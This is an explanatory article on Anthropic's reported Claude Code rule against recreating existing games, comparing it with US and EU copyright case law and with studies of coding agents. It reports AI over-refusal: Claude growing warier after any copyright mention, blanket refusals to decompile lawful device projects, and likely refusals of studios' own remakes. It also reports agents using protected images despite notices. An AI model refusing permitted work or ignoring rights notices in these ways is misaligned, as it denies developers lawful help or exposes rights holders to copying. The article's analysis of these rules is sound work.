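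Even asking Claude not to worry about copyright lowered its rate, to 19.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that just mentioning copyright may make some models more careful. If that also happens with code, a rule about copying could make Claude warier of requests the rule was never meant to cover. This is a guess, because the study looked at whether agents chose protected pictures, not whether they declined lawful work.

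The result is encouraging for short instructions, but the task was easier than judging a game in two ways. There was always a lawful picture that served just as well, such as a different mountain photograph for a hiking website, so an agent could obey the reminder and still finish the job. A studio rebuilding its 1998 game can't substitute another game. Each picture also came with a notice of its status, and game projects often contain nothing so clear. When the researchers removed the notices, many models chose protected pictures substantially more often.

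Some agents read the notice and used a protected picture anyway, reasoning that the user must already have the rights because the file was in the project folder. Claude Code would be right to assume this about a studio's own artwork, but not about artwork a fan extracted from a commercial game. Also, the reminder in this study was part of the user's request, whereas Anthropic puts its game rule in the system prompt.

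### Testing the game rule itself

Nobody appears to have published a test of either version of Anthropic's game rule. Standard tests of refusal in coding wouldn't help much, because all 13 that *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews are about malicious code.

*GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could play 100 openly licensed games and rebuild each one without seeing its code. Claude Code running Opus 5.5 scored an average of 52.67 out of 100 for faithfulness, against 55.12 for the best system. It produced a recreation of every game, which the first rule prohibited. But the runs may have taken place before the rule took effect, or on an account that hadn't received it, so they aren't evidence that Claude ignored the rule.

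The same games would be useful for measuring over-refusal, since their licences allow copying. *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026), another test of game-building agents, also uses openly licensed games, which its researchers renamed and gave altered settings. They warn that such agents could be misused to clone commercial games. Taken literally, the first rule would have blocked these harmless exercises as well as the clones.

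A fair test would send Claude the same requests under the first rule, the revised rule and no game rule. Some requests should be legitimate, including new games that mention old ones, remakes by a game's owner and openly licensed games. Others should ask for copies openly, under a new name, or by describing the game without the word "copy". The testers would need to repeat each request several times and count an unwanted substitute for a legitimate request as a wrongful refusal. They could put the first rule in the prompt, since its wording is known, but they would have to test the revised rule in Claude Code as Anthropic supplies it.

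Lu and colleagues put the average cost of having Claude build one recreation at about $28. A test of refusals that covered only Claude's first reply could be much cheaper, but it would miss cases in which Claude starts a game and stops halfway.

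## What stays blocked, and how the line compares with copyright law

As of December 2026, Claude Code should still decline to recreate someone else's specific game, even under a new title. The part about titles is slightly less certain, because the first rule explicitly covered renamed copies, while the revised rule reportedly depends on whether the user asks for a copy. But a user who types "rebuild *Terraria* and call it something else" is still asking for a copy. Anthropic doesn't appear to have changed the rule again since early November.

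### Newer models and rival tools

Osmani's October post limited the rule to Opus 5.5. Some developers now use a newer model, Fable 5.2, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether Claude Code gives it the same instruction.

Projects that the rule allows can't settle this. *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes a fighting game that Fable 5.2 built from a child's drawings of his family, their dog and twelve villains. The family had been playing *Shredder's Revenge*, but the new game has its own characters, so Fable 5.2 would have built it with or without the rule. To settle the question, someone would have to ask Fable 5.2 to copy an existing game.

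News of the rule prompted Salge (2026) to try a similar experiment with Opus 5.5, described in *Escape from Earth*. Salge gave the model a three-page idea from 2005 about an alien who needs prehistoric humans to repair a spaceship, and it made a playable game in 17 minutes. This is a small sign that requests for original games still work. However, the rule is in Claude Code's prompt, so a game made in the ordinary Claude app wouldn't test it.

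Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, has no known rule on copying games. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, as writing that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex". Gogineni was answering people who had lost access to their accounts, so the statement doesn't show what Codex does when someone asks it to copy *Terraria*.

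### Ports, decompilation and mods

The first rule doesn't mention ports, decompilation or mods, and neither do the published accounts of the revised one. Several outlets wrote as though the rule covered them. Leong described a clampdown on attempts to clone, reverse-engineer or recreate games. Parreno called the affected ports and decompilations illegal, which isn't always true. Bhutia described the Spider-Man and Batman mashup and browser versions of *World of Warcraft* and *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, and wrote that Anthropic had acted to prevent "exactly this sort of thing".

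The word "recreation" fits a browser version of *Vice City*, which reproduces a specific game, better than it fits the mashup, which doesn't. Claude could therefore reasonably decline the first and help with the second, even though the mashup may raise just as many copyright problems.

Reports of blocked reverse engineering continued after the revision. On 10 November, Koebler described a discussion thread in which several users said that Claude was "refusing to decompile anything". Many of the projects in the article involved household devices, with people wanting to remove advertising from their televisions or revive gadgets whose makers had abandoned them. A rule about games is unlikely to explain a refusal to help with either.

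VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* gives a better explanation. Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to examine devices, said that every such block he had seen was labeled "cyber". He thinks AI companies are under pressure not to help criminals and have set strict filters. That fits the view that Anthropic's cyber safeguards caused these refusals. It also explains why Codex users had similar trouble even though OpenAI has no known rule about games. Gogineni called OpenAI's blocks "mostly accidental" and said the company was fixing them.

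Koebler also mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a tool that made AI decompilation easier. According to VPNLab.io, the tool's author closed it because the decompilation community objected, not because of pressure from an AI company.

### Ideas and expression

The rule separates games in a genre from copies of one game, and American copyright law draws a similar line. Copyright protects a particular expression of an idea, such as a drawing, a melody or a passage of code, but not the idea itself. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery".

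In games, then, nobody can use copyright to own digging for ore or jumping between platforms, but copyright does protect the artwork, music and code. Much of a game falls between the two, including the layout of its levels and how its pieces look and move, and judges have to decide how much of that is expression.

**Tetris Holding v. Xio (2012).** In 2009 a small company called Xio released *Mino*, an iPhone game that looked and played very much like *Tetris*. Xio admitted copying *Tetris* on purpose, but it had taken legal advice first and argued that it had used only the rules, which copyright doesn't protect.

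The federal court in New Jersey agreed that the rules were free to use, so anyone could make a game in which the player rotates falling shapes to complete lines that then vanish. But Xio had also copied the look of the blocks, the dimensions of the board, the shadow that shows where a piece will land, and the way the board fills up when the player loses. Xio could have made a falling-block game without them. The court ruled for Tetris Holding without a trial.

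**Spry Fox v. LOLApps (2012).** In Spry Fox's *Triple Town*, the player combines three matching objects into a better one, so three patches of grass become a bush and three bushes become a tree. Wandering bears get in the way. LOLApps had been negotiating to adapt the game and had seen an unreleased version. It then published *Yeti Town*, which replaced the grass with snow and the bears with yetis.

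LOLApps asked a federal court in Washington State to dismiss the copyright claim, and the judge refused. Copyright didn't protect the idea of combining objects, but the judge thought Spry Fox could plausibly argue that *Yeti Town* had also copied its game's setting, progression of objects and general feel. Replacing bears with yetis didn't necessarily make the expression different. The companies settled within weeks, so no court decided whether *Yeti Town* infringed.

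*Data East v. Epyx* (1988), the older case, ended with the opposite result. Data East made the arcade game *Karate Champ*, and Epyx sold a karate game for home computers. Both games had two fighters, a referee, timed rounds and many of the same kicks and punches. A trial judge found infringement and stopped Epyx's sales.

The appeals court reversed the decision. Most of the shared features came from karate itself, and others came from the limits of the computer. Data East could protect its own contributions, such as its background scenes, but Epyx's were different. The judges doubted that a typical player, who was seventeen and a half according to the evidence, would think the games were alike.

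The *Tetris* and karate cases differ mainly in where the shared features came from. Any karate game needs kicks. The New Jersey court noted that *Tetris* doesn't represent anything in the real world, so Xio couldn't say that the game's subject forced it to make the same choices.

Anthropic's rule fits these cases fairly well. It allows "games in a genre", which would include another karate game, and its phrase about renamed copies would rule out *Mino*. *Yeti Town* is harder, because its maker changed the characters and scenery as well as the name. Under the revised rule, Claude might decline if a user asked for a copy of *Triple Town* with yetis, but build the same game if the user described it without naming *Triple Town*.

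The cases also leave plenty of doubt, because the *Tetris* and *Spry Fox* rulings came from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges, and *Spry Fox* was only about whether the claim could continue. Under copyright law, infringement also depends on whether the owner agreed to the copying, and neither version of the rule is reported to include that test.

### Taking a finished game apart

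Reverse engineering involves copying even when the final product contains none of the original. To read a program's code, a developer has to load it, translate it and usually save the translation. American courts have sometimes allowed this copying as fair use.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell its own games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers took apart the code of three Sega games, compared them to learn what the console required, and wrote a manual for its programmers. The appeals court held that this copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to learn the unprotected parts of the code and no other way to reach them.

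*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) extended the reasoning to a product that competed with the console itself. Connectix made software that let people play PlayStation games on a Mac. While writing it, the company repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software to see how it worked, but the finished product contained only Connectix's own code. The same appeals court again found fair use, although it accepted that Sony might lose some console sales.

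Both companies studied someone else's code to write something new. A fan who decompiles a game and publishes the result is in a weaker position, because the published code reconstructs the original, and matching decompilation aims for an exact match. In 2021 Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, sued the people behind reverse-engineered versions of two of its games, but the case produced no ruling on whether publishing such code infringes copyright.

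Section 1201 of the Copyright Act also forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a protected work, and someone can violate it without infringing copyright. That ban matters more for *Bloodborne*, which comes on an encrypted disc, than for an unencrypted Nintendo 64 cartridge. A narrow exception covers people who need to get past a lock to make their own program work with another one, but it doesn't excuse infringement.

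A software licence can also take away some of the freedom *Sega* gave. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), volunteers worked out how Blizzard's online service communicated with its games and built a free alternative server. A different appeals court ruled against them because they had accepted terms that prohibited reverse engineering, and because the exception in section 1201 didn't protect a server that let people play unauthorised copies.

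European law is more explicit. Under the EU's Software Directive, a lawful user may decompile a program when that is indispensable for making an independently written program work with it, but only the necessary parts, and only if the information isn't already readily available. A licence can't remove this right. The user can't use what they learn to make a program whose expression is substantially similar to the original's, so the exception wouldn't cover a clone. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the EU's highest court ruled that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, subject to any terms in the purchase contract.

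A refusal to decompile anything would therefore block some lawful work in both places. A refusal to recreate one game would block much less of it, because Accolade and Connectix could have done their work without rebuilding anyone's game.

### Why buying a game doesn't include the copyright

Someone who buys a boxed wargame owns the box, the map and the counters, and can resell, lend or paint over them. The publisher normally keeps the copyright, or holds it under a contract with the designer. The copyright includes the exclusive right to make copies and adaptations, subject to exceptions such as fair use. Under Section 202 of the Copyright Act, owning an object is separate from owning the copyright in it.

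The phrase "clients who own the games" in the Conflict Simulations complaint matters because it could mean clients who hold the rights or clients who only bought a copy. A publisher that holds the rights can commission a digital version, but a hobbyist who bought the game can't give a contractor permission to copy its artwork.

Digital purchases often give the buyer even less. Many shops sell a licence to use a game under certain conditions, so the customer may not own a copy. American law lets the owner of a copy of a program adapt it when that is an essential step in using it with a machine. Porting an old game for one's own computer is much easier to defend than sharing the port. The person porting it might rely on this rule or on fair use, but neither is a safe defence for someone who holds only a licence.

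A studio doesn't necessarily own the games it makes. Publishers often acquire the rights when they pay for development, and later sell them, so the people who wrote a game in 1998 may need permission to remake it in 2026.

### Seven requests compared

The table applies the revised rule, as reported, to requests a developer might make. The legal column covers American law, and the answers are probable outcomes, since small changes in the facts could alter them.

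| Request | What the rule suggests | What the law suggests | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original platformer | Build it | Lawful, because running and jumping are ideas | Whether later requests copy another game's levels or characters |
| *Terraria* under a new name | Decline, and offer an original digging game | Probably infringes if it keeps the creatures, artwork and overall look | How much the user must change before it becomes a genre game |
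| A falling-block puzzle | Build one with its own design | The rules are free, but copying the look of *Tetris* is risky | Whether Claude treats any falling-block game as *Tetris* |
| A port of a game the user bought | Probably decline, if "recreation" includes ports | Buying the game gives no right to distribute a new version | Whether a private port is lawful, and whether making it means breaking copy protection |
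| A commissioned digital board wargame | Decline, on a literal reading | Lawful with the rights holder's permission; otherwise, the rules are free but the artwork and text aren't | Who the client is, and how much of the original the developer reuses |
| A studio's remake of its own game | Osmani meant Claude to help, but it may offer a different game | Lawful if the studio still holds the rights | Whether a publisher holds them instead |
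| A mod | Probably help with a small addition | Depends on the publisher's terms and on what the mod reuses | Where a large mod becomes a recreation |

The falling-block puzzle is the best test of whether Claude can apply the line sensibly. A developer could keep the basic rules and use hexagonal pieces, a round board or a different way of clearing lines, all well within the freedom the *Tetris* court described. But the genre is so closely tied to *Tetris* that Claude may think of that game even when the request doesn't name it.

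Copyright law leaves more room for the commissioned wargame than a first reading suggests. In *DaVinci v. ZiKo* (2016), a federal court in Texas considered two card games with nearly the same rules, one set in the Wild West and the other in ancient China. The court found no infringement because the rules and the characters' abilities in play weren't protected expression. By that reasoning, a developer could reuse a wargame's movement rules if they created new text and artwork.

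A historical subject also helps, for a reason similar to the one in *Data East*. Nobody owns the position of a river at Waterloo or the list of regiments that fought there. The publisher can own its drawing of the river, and perhaps the strength ratings on the counters, which involve a designer's judgement. But a client who has paid for a digital version of a particular game probably wants the original map and counters, and those are the parts most likely to need permission.

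Court rulings on mods also conflict. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), an appeals court allowed the Game Genie, a device that let players change a game temporarily, such as by giving their character extra lives. Six years later, in *Micro Star v. FormGen*, the same court ruled against a company that had collected player-made levels for *Duke Nukem 3D* and sold them on a disc. The files contained none of the game's artwork, but the court treated the levels as unauthorised sequels about the same hero.

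The EU's highest court was relatively permissive in *Sony v. Datel* in 2024. It held that software didn't infringe the copyright in a game's program by changing values in a PlayStation Portable's memory while leaving the game's code unchanged. The ruling wouldn't help someone who copied characters or artwork.

Many publishers allow mods, and some supply tools for making them, so a lot of modding happens with permission. Claude could read a publisher's modding terms if the developer put them in the project folder. Reading those terms is much easier than deciding whether a new level counts as a sequel.

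### The case for a rule simpler than the law

The strictest part of the rule is that it doesn't mention ownership. The reason is practical, since Claude can't verify who owns a game. A contract in the project folder might be genuine, forged or out of date, and even having the original source code proves little, because private Nintendo code leaked online in 2020.

Claude would also do badly if it tried to decide each case as a court does. The judges in *Data East* had both games, plus evidence and arguments from each side, and the trial judge and the appeals court still disagreed. Claude often has only a one-sentence request and an empty project folder. A short rule at least gives developers some idea of what to expect.

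The other main argument is speed. *Mino* appeared in 2009, and the court ruled against it in 2012. A ruling three years later does little to help a small studio if a copy takes one night. AI has reduced the work of copying other products too. Koebler (2026), in *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI*, quotes a guitar pedal maker who claimed to have decompiled three competitors' products in 72 hours and said they could "in theory" put the results in a box and sell them. Nobody has confirmed that claim, and Mike Nolan, who studies open-source software, told Koebler that copied programs still need a lot of maintenance. That may not matter to a scammer who wants only a few weeks of sales.

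The speed argument supports stopping copies early, but the rule covers only one coding tool, and people who want a copy can move to another. According to VPNLab.io, Brown told the news site 404 Media that he was buying hardware to run models himself, because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". His work is lawful research, but someone making clones could buy hardware too. The rule may still deter casual copying, since running a capable model at home takes money and skill.

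### The case against it

The rule mostly burdens developers who obey it. Someone who lies about owning a game can also avoid the word "copy", while a studio that truthfully asks Claude to remake its old game gives Claude the clearest possible reason to refuse. Copyright law would allow the remake if the studio held the rights.

The lack of verification is also a weaker excuse than it appears. American law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove an infringing copy without first proving ownership. The person making the request must state, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner. Anthropic could ask developers to confirm that they hold the rights or have permission, record the answer with the account, and close the account if the statement proved false.

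Some people would lie in a declaration, but paying customers are easier to trace than anonymous visitors, and a recorded statement would give Anthropic more to act on than a guess by Claude would. A declaration would help the Conflict Simulations owner if publishers had commissioned the work, and it would give an honest contractor a reason to check first. It would be least convincing from someone who wants to rebuild a famous game from an empty folder, so Anthropic could reasonably ask for more in that case.

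Preservation is harder to fit into such a system, because the person doing the work usually doesn't own the game. A 2023 study by the Video Game History Foundation estimated that 87 per cent of older games were endangered, in the sense that they were no longer on sale, but copies of many of them survive. People can often preserve these games by keeping the original files and improving emulators, which doesn't require Claude to recreate a game.

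A port or decompilation is more useful when emulation works badly or the game needs a server that its publisher has shut down. American law allows this only in limited cases. The current exemptions to section 1201 let libraries, archives and museums break copy protection on some games that are no longer reasonably available, but they can't let people play those games remotely. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against allowing remote access, partly because it could harm the market for old games.

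An exception in Anthropic's rule for every old game would therefore allow more than the law does. An exception for recognised archives would be easier to justify and would need few new procedures, since Anthropic already adjusts access for approved security researchers. But it wouldn't help the volunteers who do much of the practical work from home. Most of them have no institution to vouch for them, and some work on games whose owners would object.
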